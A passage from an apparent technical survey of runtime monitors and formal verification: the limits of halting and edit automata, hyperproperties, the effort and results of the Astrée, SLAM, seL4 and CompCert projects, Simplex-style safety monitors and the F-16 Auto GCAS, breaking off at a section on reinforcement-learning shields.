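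In the 2002 paper, Bauer and colleagues imposed much the same restriction by requiring the monitor to pass on each acceptable action before it received the next one. Under that requirement, edit automata can enforce only safety properties on a program that might do anything. They can enforce more, including some liveness requirements, if someone has analyzed or modified the program beforehand. For example, if the program is known to always send a signal before it exits, the monitor can wait for the signal and then release any resource the program hasn't released.

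### Stricter rules and combined rules

Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a safety property by enforcing a stricter rule, since removing traces from a program never makes it violate a safety property. For example, a monitor that blocks every Send also enforces "no Send after FileRead". This monitor is sound but not transparent, because it also stops programs that send without having read a file. Bauer and colleagues call enforcement that needs only soundness "conservative". They observe that, at the extreme, a monitor that halts on every input conservatively enforces every property that the empty trace satisfies.

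This gives prohibitions a practical advantage. Someone who can't say precisely which behavior is unacceptable can forbid a larger, simpler set that contains it, and the result is still sound. A stricter rule can also be enforceable when the original isn't. For example, a monitor that can't ensure on-time delivery can refuse all requests, so that no deadline is missed. In both cases, the monitor also blocks acceptable behavior, and the soundness theorem doesn't limit how much.

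Halting monitors also combine easily. If several of them watch the same program, it can take a step only if all of them allow it, so together they enforce all of their rules. A system's policy can therefore be written as a collection of small rules, which Schneider recommends because a single large rule is difficult to understand. Different parts of the system can then enforce different rules. For example, each computer in a network can run the monitor for the rules that concern it.

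The combination is sound, but it may permit the program to do little. Suppose one rule forbids taking apples before paying and another forbids paying before taking the apples. Either rule alone permits purchases, but together they prevent any. Adding a rule can remove permitted traces but never add any, so a list that covers every feared outcome may also exclude the behavior the system exists for.

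Edit automata don't combine so simply, because one monitor may insert an action that another forbids. For example, one monitor might enforce the rule against sending after reading, while another sends a message to report each file access. If the second monitor runs after the first, its messages will break the rule. Bauer and colleagues point out that this can't happen if the two monitors deal with entirely separate actions.

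### Requirements that relate several traces

Some important requirements concern a system's whole set of traces rather than any single trace, such as the requirement that the die be able to come up six. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) formalizes such requirements as hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is one of those sets.

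Their examples include a requirement that the average response time over all of a system's runs be below one second. Whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Most of their examples concern information flow, meaning what people can learn about a secret by observing a system. A classic information-flow requirement, called noninterference, is that the commands of users with access to secrets must not affect what other users observe.

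The simplest case involves one secret bit. The requirement is that the possible outputs must not depend on the bit. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, choosing among them arbitrarily. Either output is possible whatever the secret is, so the system meets the requirement. A second system always outputs the secret bit and clearly violates it. Their traces, written as (secret, output), are:

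- first system: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1)
- second system: (0, 0), (1, 1)

Every trace of the second system is also a trace of the first, so the second system satisfies every property of single traces that the first satisfies. A monitor that observes a secret of 1 and an output of 1 cannot determine which system it is watching.

In the same example, a monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule. Let Q be the set of traces that the monitor lets through. The monitor must be sound for any program, including one that produces only some of the traces in Q. If Q contained both (0, 0) and (1, 1), the leaking system would pass, and if it contained both (0, 1) and (1, 0), a system that outputs the opposite of the secret would pass. To allow an output for both values of the secret, Q must therefore fix the output in advance, for instance by permitting only (0, 0) and (1, 0).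 This rule also forbids most of what the harmless first system does.

Schneider explains that halting monitors meant to prevent information flow generally enforce a stricter policy, one that also forbids some executions that leak nothing. Bauer and colleagues mention access control as a typical substitute, which keeps a program from revealing a secret by not letting it read the secret, even for legitimate uses. "No Send after FileRead" is a looser substitute that lets a program read a file but then blocks all messages, including those unrelated to the file's contents.

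A substitute like this may still leak, because an observer can see the program halt. Suppose a program reads a file and then tries to send a message only if the first bit in the file is 1. The monitor blocks the message, but anyone who notices that the program has stopped learns the bit. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason why shutting a system down can't ensure privacy. Some formal definitions of secure information flow deliberately ignore leaks of this kind.

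*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) concludes that guardrails for language-model agents can't enforce requirements that relate several traces, because they also monitor only single traces.

A mechanism with access to more than one trace can enforce more. Coenen and colleagues study two arrangements. In the first, the mechanism runs a fixed number of copies of the system side by side and can compare them. If two copies receive the same public inputs but their public outputs begin to differ, it can correct the outputs. In the second, the system runs in sessions one after another, and the mechanism keeps a record of earlier sessions but can no longer change what happened in them.

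Both arrangements allow sound and transparent enforcement of some hyperproperties. The mechanism has to solve a game against the environment, as in synthesis, and intervenes as soon as the system reaches a position from which the environment could force a violation. In experiments with the side-by-side arrangement, a prototype could handle long traces once it had solved the initial game. With sessions, enforcement is undecidable in general, but algorithms exist for safety requirements and for guarantees that cover only the rest of the current session. Neither arrangement can enforce a requirement that some particular trace be possible, such as the die's six, because the missing trace could always occur in a later session.

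## What verification projects spent and found

The records of large verification projects give some indication of how much work a narrow prohibition saves on a real program, which complexity bounds don't show. The analyzer Astrée and Microsoft's checker SLAM prove that programs follow limited rules. The developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler proved full functional correctness, which here means that the code does only what a detailed specification of its functions allows.

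### Flight software without run-time errors

In C, a run-time error is an operation such as dividing by zero, reading outside an array or producing a number too large for its variable. After most of these errors, the language no longer defines what the program does. The absence of run-time errors is a narrow requirement that takes almost no work to specify, because the C standard already identifies most of the forbidden operations and nobody has to write a new specification for each program.

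Astrée, developed at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, looks for run-time errors without running the program. For each point in the code, it computes a set of states that contains every state the program can reach there, and usually some that it can't. If no state in the set causes an error, no run-time error can happen there. Otherwise Astrée raises an alarm, which is false if only unreachable states cause the error. According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the tool signals every possible run-time error but occasionally signals one that can't happen.

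False alarms take a lot of work to investigate because an engineer must trace each one backwards through the code. Skipping them is risky, because an alarm that an engineer wrongly dismisses can hide others. Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 10 and two consecutive lines compute 1/x. Astrée warns only about the first line, since it assumes that a run with x = 0 has already stopped there.

*Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, describes how they dealt with Astrée's alarms on a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each analysis took about six hours on a PC. The first produced 467 alarms, and adjusting general settings reduced them to 327. Many came from one function that interpolates between neighboring entries of a table and divides by the difference between two of its values. In the case they examined, neighboring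 values always differed by more than 1, so the divisor couldn't be zero, but Astrée's set of states was too coarse to rule out zero. Souyris and Delmas added a hint that made Astrée analyze each table position separately. The total fell to 11, because the function's imprecise results had also caused alarms elsewhere.

One of the remaining alarms was genuine. The program added two constants and stored the sum, 3,090,427,953, in a variable that can hold at most 2,147,483,647. Most compilers handle this sensibly, but the C standard doesn't specify the result. A user from industry who was not an expert in the method eventually eliminated all the false alarms.

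This was possible because Astrée's developers had built the tool for this kind of program. Mauborgne recounts in *ASTRÉE* that they started informally in December 2001 with 10,000 lines of avionics code. They later added methods for calculating, for example, how large a digital filter's output can become. Without those methods, the tool reported many overflows that couldn't occur. AbsInt, which sells Astrée, says that in 2003 the tool took 80 minutes to prove that 132,000 lines of an Airbus model's primary flight-control software had no run-time errors. According to IEEE CSS (2019), Astrée analyzed the A380's fly-by-wire code in 14 hours without a false alarm.

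The same property was much harder to prove for avionics software whose tasks run concurrently. AstréeA, a version of the tool for such software, was used on 1.6 million lines of Airbus code. The French research agency ANR reports that after four years AstréeA could analyze all of the code but still raised many alarms. The difficulty of proving the same prohibition therefore depends heavily on the code.

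### Rules for device drivers

A device driver is a program that an operating system uses to control hardware. Drivers must follow rules when they call the operating system's functions. For example, a driver must alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. SLAM checks whether drivers follow such rules, and Microsoft packaged it for driver developers as the Static Driver Verifier.

Each rule is a small automaton, much like Schneider's security automata, but SLAM checks it against all possible runs before the driver is used. SLAM first replaces the driver with a simplified program that keeps only a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the lock is held. If the simplified program can't break the rule, neither can the driver. If the simplified program can break it, SLAM tests whether the driver could follow the same path, and adds another fact if it couldn't.

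*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* describes a driver that acquires a lock if x > 0 and later releases it if x > 0. SLAM's first simplified version of the driver has no information about x, so it can release the lock without acquiring it, which breaks the locking rule. The real driver can't do this. Once SLAM adds the fact "x > 0" to the simplified version, the proof succeeds.

*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* reports a test in which Microsoft's team checked 80 rules on 100 drivers totaling 450,000 lines of code. The 8,000 checks took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, and over 97% ended with either a proof or a reported bug. Of the reported defects, 90% were real for drivers based on an older Windows interface and 98% for those based on a newer one. While developing Windows 7, Microsoft ran the checker after all its other tools and still found 270 real bugs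 in 140 drivers.

The person who checks a driver supplies only the files needed to build it, but other people first had to write the rules. Early on, a senior manager said, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." The team tested its first rules on drivers with deliberately planted bugs, then refined them after discussing the results with the drivers' owners. After the team wrote guidelines in 2007, interns could write rules that found real bugs. Of the more than 210 rules in the version for Windows 7, experts in formal verification wrote only 60. The team also had to write simplified models of the Windows functions that drivers call, and the reliability of a proof depends on how accurate those models are.

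SLAM can't handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, and in practice it can't prove rules that depend on how a program organizes linked data in memory. Such rules may be as short as the lock rule, but proving them requires invariants about the data. Drivers suited SLAM well because most of their rules depend mainly on the order of function calls.

### The full specification of a kernel

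A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves as much as possible to ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Its developers proved that the C code always follows an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports that the verified part is 7,500 lines of C and the proof is 200,000 lines. People wrote the proof by hand, and a computer program checked every step.

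The proof rules out many kinds of error at once. The article *seL4* explains that the kernel never reads outside an array, follows a null pointer or divides by zero, so the proof covers most of what Astrée proves for flight software. The proof also shows that every call to the kernel ends, which is a liveness property.

The most detailed account of the cost comes from Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the correctness proof took about 20.5:

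| Part of the correctness proof | Effort |
|---|---|
| General tools and proof libraries | 9 person-years |
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Setting up a second, executable specification | 3 person-months |
| Proof that the executable specification follows the abstract one | 8 person-years |
| Proof that the C code follows the executable specification | 3 person-years |

Klein and colleagues estimate that repeating the work for a similar kernel would take 6 person-years, since the tools and methods now exist.

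About 80% of the 8 person-years in the fourth row went into invariants, and the other 20% into showing that the two specifications correspond. Invariants therefore took roughly 6.4 of the 11 person-years that the team spent on proofs about seL4 itself. Proving even a narrow prohibition can require some of this work on invariants. For example, the kernel must never reuse memory that is still in use. Programs hold capabilities, which are tokens that grant access to objects in memory, and a tree records which capability came from which. Before reusing a region, the kernel checks only whether the capability for that region has any descendants in the tree. To prove that this quick check is enough, the team had to show that every kernel operation keeps the tree accurate.

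A team that wanted to prove only this rule would have needed those invariants too. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, most of them interconnected, but their effort figures don't show how many a proof of memory safety alone would have required. Proving only memory safety might save a modest amount of effort for a kernel, where memory safety depends on complicated bookkeeping, and much more for flight software that uses short loops and little linked data.

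Verifying changes to the kernel also takes a lot of work. A local optimization that took one day to write took two or three days to verify. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions about capabilities throughout the kernel, so repairing the proofs took about a person-year. By comparison, rerunning Astrée on the Airbus program takes six hours, although an engineer may have to deal with new alarms.

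### Security proofs built on the kernel proof

After the correctness proof, the seL4 team proved several prohibitions that matter for security. One is integrity, which means a program can't change any part of the system without authorization. Proving integrity, and that no program can gain more authority than a stated policy allows, took 7.4 person-months, about 6% of the 11 person-years. The team proved both properties for the abstract specification, and the correctness proof then guaranteed them for the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving them directly for the code would have taken about ten times as much effort.

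Establishing confidentiality, which means that no program can obtain information it isn't authorized to read, took 40.7 person-months. Confidentiality is a hyperproperty, and it doesn't always carry over from a specification to code. If the specification leaves an output open, as in Clarkson and Schneider's example of the secret bit, code that always outputs the secret still satisfies the specification. The team had to remove such choices from the specification wherever the outcome was visible to a program, and then repair the correctness proof. Those two tasks took 18.5 person-months. Replacing the scheduler, whose decisions could leak information, took 1.8, and the confidentiality proof took 20.4.

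Klein and colleagues believe that proving confidentiality directly for the C code would have taken at least as much effort as the original 20 person-years. Nobody tried it, so this is an estimate. If it is roughly right, proving confidentiality was practical because the team already had a full correctness proof. An engineer who wants only one such guarantee can't assume that proving it will take a small fraction of the work of proving full correctness.

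### A compiler with a short specification

CompCert translates C into machine code. Its main theorem is that if a C program never performs an undefined operation, the machine code behaves as the C program should. The specification only requires the two programs to behave alike, but stating it precisely takes formal definitions of both C and the machine's language. In an early version with 42,000 lines of definitions and proofs, 14% of the lines described the compiler itself, 10% defined the languages and 76% were proof. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives later totals of 50,000 lines and 4 person-years.

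The CompCert compiler uses an unverified procedure to decide which values to keep in registers, the processor's few fast storage locations. Two values that the program needs at the same time can't share a register, so a small verified checker then looks for conflicts, and compilation stops if it finds one. Checking a proposed assignment is much simpler than proving that the procedure always finds a valid one, and it prevents wrong machine code just as well.

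CompCert's theorem also permits the compiler to fail, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, just as the sorting routine that does nothing satisfies the array rule. Testing is needed to show whether CompCert succeeds on useful programs. So even a proof that people describe as full correctness can leave out part of what users need.

It took years of further work before an aircraft manufacturer could get formal credit for using the compiler. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that the compiler had qualified for use on a computer in the ATR 42/72 aircraft, the first time that using a compiler could count toward the certification of critical avionics software. The project called the qualification a huge effort, and the 2011 figure of 4 person-years doesn't include it.

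### Comparing the costs

| Project | Code | What it proves | Human effort | Automation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrée | about 200,000 lines in the Airbus study | no run-time errors | several years of tool development, then tuning for each program | automatic analysis in about 6 hours | 467 alarms at first, no false ones at the end |
| SLAM | drivers of up to about 30,000 lines | rules for calling Windows functions | tool development, over 210 rules and models of Windows | automatic for the driver's developer | 2% or 10% of reported defects, depending on the interface |
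| seL4 | 7,500 verified lines of C | the C code follows its full specification | 20.5 person-years, including 9 for general tools | handwritten proof, checked by computer | none in this sense |
| CompCert | about 6,000 lines of compiler definitions in an early version | machine code behaves like the C program | 4 person-years by 2011 | handwritten proof, checked by computer | none in this sense |

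A handwritten proof produces no false alarms, but a failed proof attempt creates similar work, because someone must find out whether the code, the specification or an invariant is at fault. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications. About half of them fixed bugs, and the rest made the proof easier.

The projects in the table differed in more than the property they checked, so the table can't show how much of the apparent, very large advantage of limited rules comes from the property itself. Astrée analyzed code generated automatically from diagrams, with very simple loops, while the seL4 code is full of pointers and its parts depend closely on one another. But the seL4 team designed the kernel to make verification easier, limited the proof to a single processor, and turned off interrupts during most kernel operations. Microsoft had to check drivers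 that already existed.

The reported figures also cover different work. The seL4 figure includes developing general proof tools, whereas the published results for Astrée and SLAM give no total for the effort of building those tools. That effort can be spread over many programs, so the advantage of limited rules would be smaller for someone who had to build a tool for a single program. Tools also improved over time. In the 1970s, a project to verify a secure version of Unix completed 90% of its specification but only 20% of its code proofs in 5 person-years.

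Successful projects are also more likely to appear in such comparisons. Klein and colleagues mention that another team tried to prove the functional correctness of Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one machine. The team abandoned the attempt and demonstrated its methods on a small, idealized system instead. This is some evidence that full correctness was too hard to prove for large existing programs when automatic tools could already check limited rules on thousands of lines. There is much weaker evidence about how much effort the narrower property saves when the code and tools are the same.

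### Where faults remained

The proofs found many faults that testing had missed. Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in seL4's C code before the main work on the C proof began, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and a good number could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers to see whether its proof made a practical difference. They spent three years running the compilers on random programs from a generator called Csmith, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested produced wrong machine code for some valid program without warning.

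*A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) reproduces a passage from the study reporting that CompCert's middle stages, where most optimization takes place, had none of the bugs that the researchers had found in those stages of every other compiler. About six years of processor time spent testing the version under development in early 2011 uncovered no wrong machine code. Random testing can't show that no such errors exist, but it had found them in every other compiler.

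The faults that did appear in CompCert lay outside the proof in three different ways:

- **Unverified code.** The theorem doesn't cover the whole compiler. In July 2023, the developers fixed minor problems in the unverified part that first processes the C text. They had brought other pieces, including the parser in 2014, into the verified part.
- **The specification.** In March 2013, the developers corrected their formal definition of C, which had not treated pointers just past the end of an array as the C standard does. A proof can't detect this kind of error, because it takes the definition of C as given.
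- **Behavior that the theorem permits.** A comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* reports that, after CompCert gained support for larger integers, Csmith found several cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. The compiler produced no wrong code, so the theorem still held, but the user got no program.

For seL4, the known gaps are mainly in the assumptions. The original proof assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and boot code were correct. The team later spent about 2 person-years extending the proof to the machine code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. They found no compiler bugs, only harmless mismatches between their definition of C and the compiler's. According to the seL4 project, machine-checked proofs now exist for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors.

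The confidentiality proof doesn't cover information that leaks through timing, because the formal models don't represent time. They also include little about caches, the small memories in which a processor keeps recently used data. A program that measures how long its own operations take may therefore learn something about another program without contradicting the theorem. The proof also applies only if the system switches off all interrupts except the timer's, because seL4 doesn't properly separate different programs' interrupts.

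Verifying narrow prohibitions also depends on assumptions about the program's environment. SLAM's results depend on handwritten models of Windows, and Astrée's depend on the user's description of the program's inputs. Souyris and Delmas also point out that a program without run-time errors can still be unsafe. For example, flight software can move a control surface in the wrong direction without causing an overflow.

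### The cost of writing specifications

Writing seL4's abstract specification took 4 person-months, and the proofs about the kernel took 11 person-years, so specification was about 3% of the combined effort. If a machine had written all the proofs without human effort, the total work would have been far smaller, and nearly all of it would have been specification.

The 4 months probably understate the difficulty, because work on the proof led to corrections in the specification. Of the roughly 500 changes in the first stage, about 300 were to the abstract specification. The proof of the C code then revealed 34 restrictions, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers, that should have been in the specifications. If people no longer work through the proofs themselves, they will need another way to notice such omissions.

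SLAM automated the proving, but its developers still had to choose the rules, express them precisely, remove errors from them and describe the surrounding system. The designers of the newer Windows driver interface even tried to change the interface when they couldn't express a rule naturally. Training and guidelines reduced the effort of writing rules. Each rule also applied to thousands of drivers, which reduced the effort per driver in a way that isn't possible with a specification for a single program.

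Klein and colleagues concede that a correctness proof shows only that the code has no more bugs than its specification. They recommend also proving that the specification has the properties users need, as they did with integrity and confidentiality. Narrow prohibitions are useful even when a complete specification exists, because it is much easier to judge whether "no program changes another's memory without permission" is the right requirement than to judge thousands of lines describing what a kernel does.

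## What safety monitors on aircraft have done in service

A monitor on an aircraft can't simply halt the program that flies it, but it can hand control to a fallback controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. In this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, an untrusted main controller flies the aircraft while the monitor checks its commands. A switching rule determines when the monitor must hand over control. Crenshaw (2008), summarizing a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, explains that the combined system keeps the safety of the fallback controller and gains the features of the main one.

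A sorting system can work the same way. An untrusted routine sorts a copy of the array, and a monitor checks the result. If the result is wrong or late, a verified bubble sort sorts the original. The system's output is always correct, however bad the untrusted routine is. A sorting system can discard a bad result and start again, but an aircraft's monitor has to hand over control while the fallback controller can still recover the aircraft.

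### When the monitor has to switch

The monitor must check whether the aircraft can still avoid breaking a rule, as well as whether it is breaking one now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, but it can no longer stop in time.

Let A be the set of states that satisfy the rule, and let R be the set of recoverable states, from which the fallback controller keeps the system in A forever. R is part of A, and its size depends on the fallback: better brakes make more states recoverable. The main controller proposes a new command u at regular intervals. If the system is in state x, write F(x, u) for its state one interval after it starts to carry out u. The monitor allows u only if

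F(x, u) ∈ R

and the system stays in A during the interval. Otherwise the fallback takes over. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* describes the same check in words: the monitor works out what would happen if the main controller acted for one more interval and the fallback acted from then on.

Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. If the monitor allows a command, the next state is recoverable because the monitor has checked that it is. If the monitor blocks the command, the fallback acts, and the next state is recoverable because the fallback never takes the system out of R. Being in R is therefore an invariant, and the system never breaks the rule. The proof works for any main controller, including a person or a neural network.

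Suppose the car travels at 20 meters per second, its brakes slow it by 5 meters per second every second, and the monitor checks it ten times a second. If the car brakes immediately, it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. If the main controller coasts for one interval first, the car travels another 2 meters, so it needs 42 meters. If the main controller instead accelerates by 2 meters per second squared for that interval, the car travels slightly farther and ends up slightly faster, so it needs about 42.8 meters. At 42.5 meters from the wall, the monitor lets the main controller coast but not accelerate.

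*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common shortcut of shrinking R by a margin that allows for the fastest possible change during one interval. The monitor then switches whenever the state leaves the smaller set, regardless of the main controller's command. This is easier to compute, but the car in the example would brake at 42.5 meters even if the main controller's command was only to coast.

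Engineers rarely know R exactly. The guarantee fails if their estimate includes states from which the fallback can't recover, and the monitor interferes too often if the estimate leaves out many recoverable states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that how engineers characterize the recoverable region limits safe switching. The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it waits until the fallback has stabilized the system.

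Hobbs and colleagues point out that such a mechanism is usually simpler to verify than the main controller, and that engineers don't have to verify it again when they change the main controller. The guarantee still depends on how well the model F matches the real aircraft. The monitor and the fallback must also run in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses, so a crash of the underlying operating system can remove the protection.

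### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies this idea to a human pilot. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which an undamaged aircraft hits the ground, often because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), and the Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014.

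The system uses the aircraft's position, velocity and performance data, along with a digital terrain map, to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

In Simplex terms, the pilot is the main controller and the roll and pull are the fallback. The last instant is the latest point at which this maneuver still clears the ground. As a rough example, suppose an F-16 dives at 45 degrees at 200 meters per second and takes one second to roll level. It loses about 140 meters of altitude during the roll and, if its speed stays constant, about 290 meters during the pull. Over flat ground, the system therefore has to act at about 430 meters, plus an allowance for the time between checks and for errors in the data.

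Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned him, and his instructor called him three times over the radio. Auto GCAS took over at the moment of the third call, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

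### Why avoiding the ground came last

The designers gave the system three main requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

An introduction from the FAA VAIL project explains why avoiding ground collisions, the system's purpose, ranks last among its priorities. If an automatic system constantly interferes with normal flying, pilots turn it off and lose its protection. A needless pull-up can also endanger pilots by distracting or disorienting them. The designers' paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

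In the terms of enforcement theory, the designers ranked transparency above soundness. Fighter pilots often have to fly low and fast toward rising ground, and a monitor that acted whenever a crash was conceivable would interfere with this, although in principle it would prevent more crashes. Waiting until the last instant gives a pilot who is still in control time to pull up first, but it leaves the system little room for error when it does act.

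### The record since 2014

In the latest documented count, from December 2026, a Lockheed Martin executive credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Asia Times explains that the number of pilots is higher because one of the aircraft had two seats. The total has grown slowly from AFRL's earlier count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, made when the most recent confirmed save was in July 2020.

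The manufacturer and the Air Force are both interested parties, and calling an event a save requires judging what would otherwise have happened, since pilots sometimes wake up in time. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese pilot whose F-16 didn't have the system blacked out in December 2025 and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before calls from another aircraft roused him. Lockheed Martin says the student in the Arizona case regained consciousness during the automatic maneuver and pulled harder himself. But the system began that recovery while he was unconscious, and it seems unlikely that all twelve aircraft would have survived without it.

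These totals don't come with a count of needless activations, so they don't show how well the system meets its second requirement. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but gives no count of crashes that happened despite it.

Asia Times reports that early versions of the system had problems with data and that engineers reworked it between 2003 and 2010. In 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, test pilots were still testing fixes for problems that had appeared in the field. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system can't act if the aircraft's mission computer fails, because it depends on that computer's data. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* identifies the same weakness in Simplex systems generally.

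A pilot can also fly into a place that no maneuver can escape, such as a narrow canyon with a closed end. Having only one recovery maneuver makes this problem worse, since a turn may clear terrain that a straight pull-up would not. Trombetta's *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* covers a version with several escape paths.

### What made this hazard manageable

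Monitors are unusually well suited to preventing collisions with the ground. The aircraft can measure its position and speed, engineers know how an F-16 responds to a roll and a pull, and the terrain is mapped and does not move. The air above an aircraft is nearly always free of terrain, so one short maneuver is enough in most situations. Even with these advantages, the rule was much easier to state than to enforce without annoying pilots. Lockheed Martin says the system drew on nearly three decades of research.

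Other rules lack some of these advantages. Hobbs and colleagues discuss a rule that two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 meters apart. This rule is just as short, but the second aircraft moves, so a monitor has to predict what that aircraft's pilot or controller will do.

Auto GCAS also needs to fly the aircraft for only a few seconds before the pilot can resume. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for civil aircraft, can't rely on a pilot to finish the flight. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* explains that Autoland starts when a passenger presses a button or when the system detects that the pilot has stopped interacting with the aircraft. It then chooses an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, radios air traffic control and lands. These requirements are much closer to a complete specification of flying than "pull up" is. Daleo (2026), in *More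 Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which succeeded but is weak evidence about reliability.

### Where the list of bad outcomes comes from

A monitor can only enforce the rules people give it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to methods that concentrate on failing parts, because accidents often come from missing or wrong requirements. In *Generating Formal Model-Based Safety Requirements for Complex, Software- and Human-Intensive Systems*, Thomas and Leveson (2012) argue that traditional safety techniques overlook flawed requirements and harmful interactions between components.

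NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that its software had probably mistaken a jolt from the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut off the engines too early. Tests had shown that the legs were likely to produce such signals, but nobody changed the requirements for the touchdown logic, according to an official report quoted in material from SPRi, a South Korean software institute. "Never shut off the engines above the surface" would have been the right rule, but a monitor that relied on the same touchdown sensors would have failed to enforce it.

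One reply to the objection comes from Leveson's own method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers first list the losses they can't accept, then the hazards that could lead to them, then the constraints that would prevent those hazards. The *STPA Handbook* recommends starting while the design is still a concept and refining the constraints as the design develops. Leveson (2018) and engineers at the aircraft maker Embraer applied the method to the system that handles cabin air, pressurization and ice protection on a generic airliner. They first identified unsafe behaviors, then derived the requirements from those behaviors.

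Engineers can therefore use hazard analysis to list prohibitions systematically without first describing all correct behavior. They can't use it to prove that the list is complete, and they need a good understanding of how the parts of a system affect one another. The designers of Auto GCAS could draw on decades of accident reports, which showed that flight into the ground was the main cause of death among F-16 pilots, but engineers building a new kind of system have no such record.

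### Learned controllers under monitors

The saves credited to Auto GCAS all involve human pilots. Evidence about learned flight controllers comes from tests and simulations, and much of it doesn't involve a monitor. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes NASA flights between 2006 and 2008 that compared an aircraft's handling with and without a neural network adapting the controls. When control surfaces failed, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch control to occasional rolling oscillations. NASA's next project, which began in 2009, made thorough verification of such controls a main objective.

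Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, let the fallback be a neural network too. Their monitor checks at run time whether the fallback's planned commands are safe, so nobody has to verify the fallback in advance. In a case study, the method provably prevented collisions between modeled F-16s flying in groups, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

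More recent work has also stayed at the testing stage. In February, AIAA (2026) relayed a report that Air Force test pilots had used AI aboard an experimental fighter to evade a simulated missile, but it did not describe a monitor. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies learning to the monitor instead of the controller. It uses simulated flights to calibrate alerts for test pilots when engineers find it hard to define exactly what counts as unsafe. The monitor's guarantee is statistical, and the pilot still has to respond to the alert.

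A learned controller could also rely on a monitor more heavily than pilots do. Pilots seldom need Auto GCAS, but a poorly trained controller might approach the edge of the recoverable region on every flight, and errors in the engineers' estimate of R matter most there. After a recovery, a pilot who has regained consciousness knows to stay away from the ground, but the same learned controller may steer straight back toward it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend using monitors to supplement confidence in the main controller, not to replace it.

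## Experiments with shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner repeatedly chooses an action, observes what happens and receives a number called the reward. It gradually adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time.

A learner starts by trying actions mostly at random, so it may discover that a cliff is dangerous only by driving over it. A shield is a monitor that removes or replaces unsafe actions. An algorithm computes the shield from a safety property and a model of the environment, so engineers don't have to design a fallback controller like the F-16's roll and pull. Researchers have also tested shields in a way they can't test aircraft monitors in service, because they can run the same learner thousands of times with and without a shield.

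### How to compute a shield

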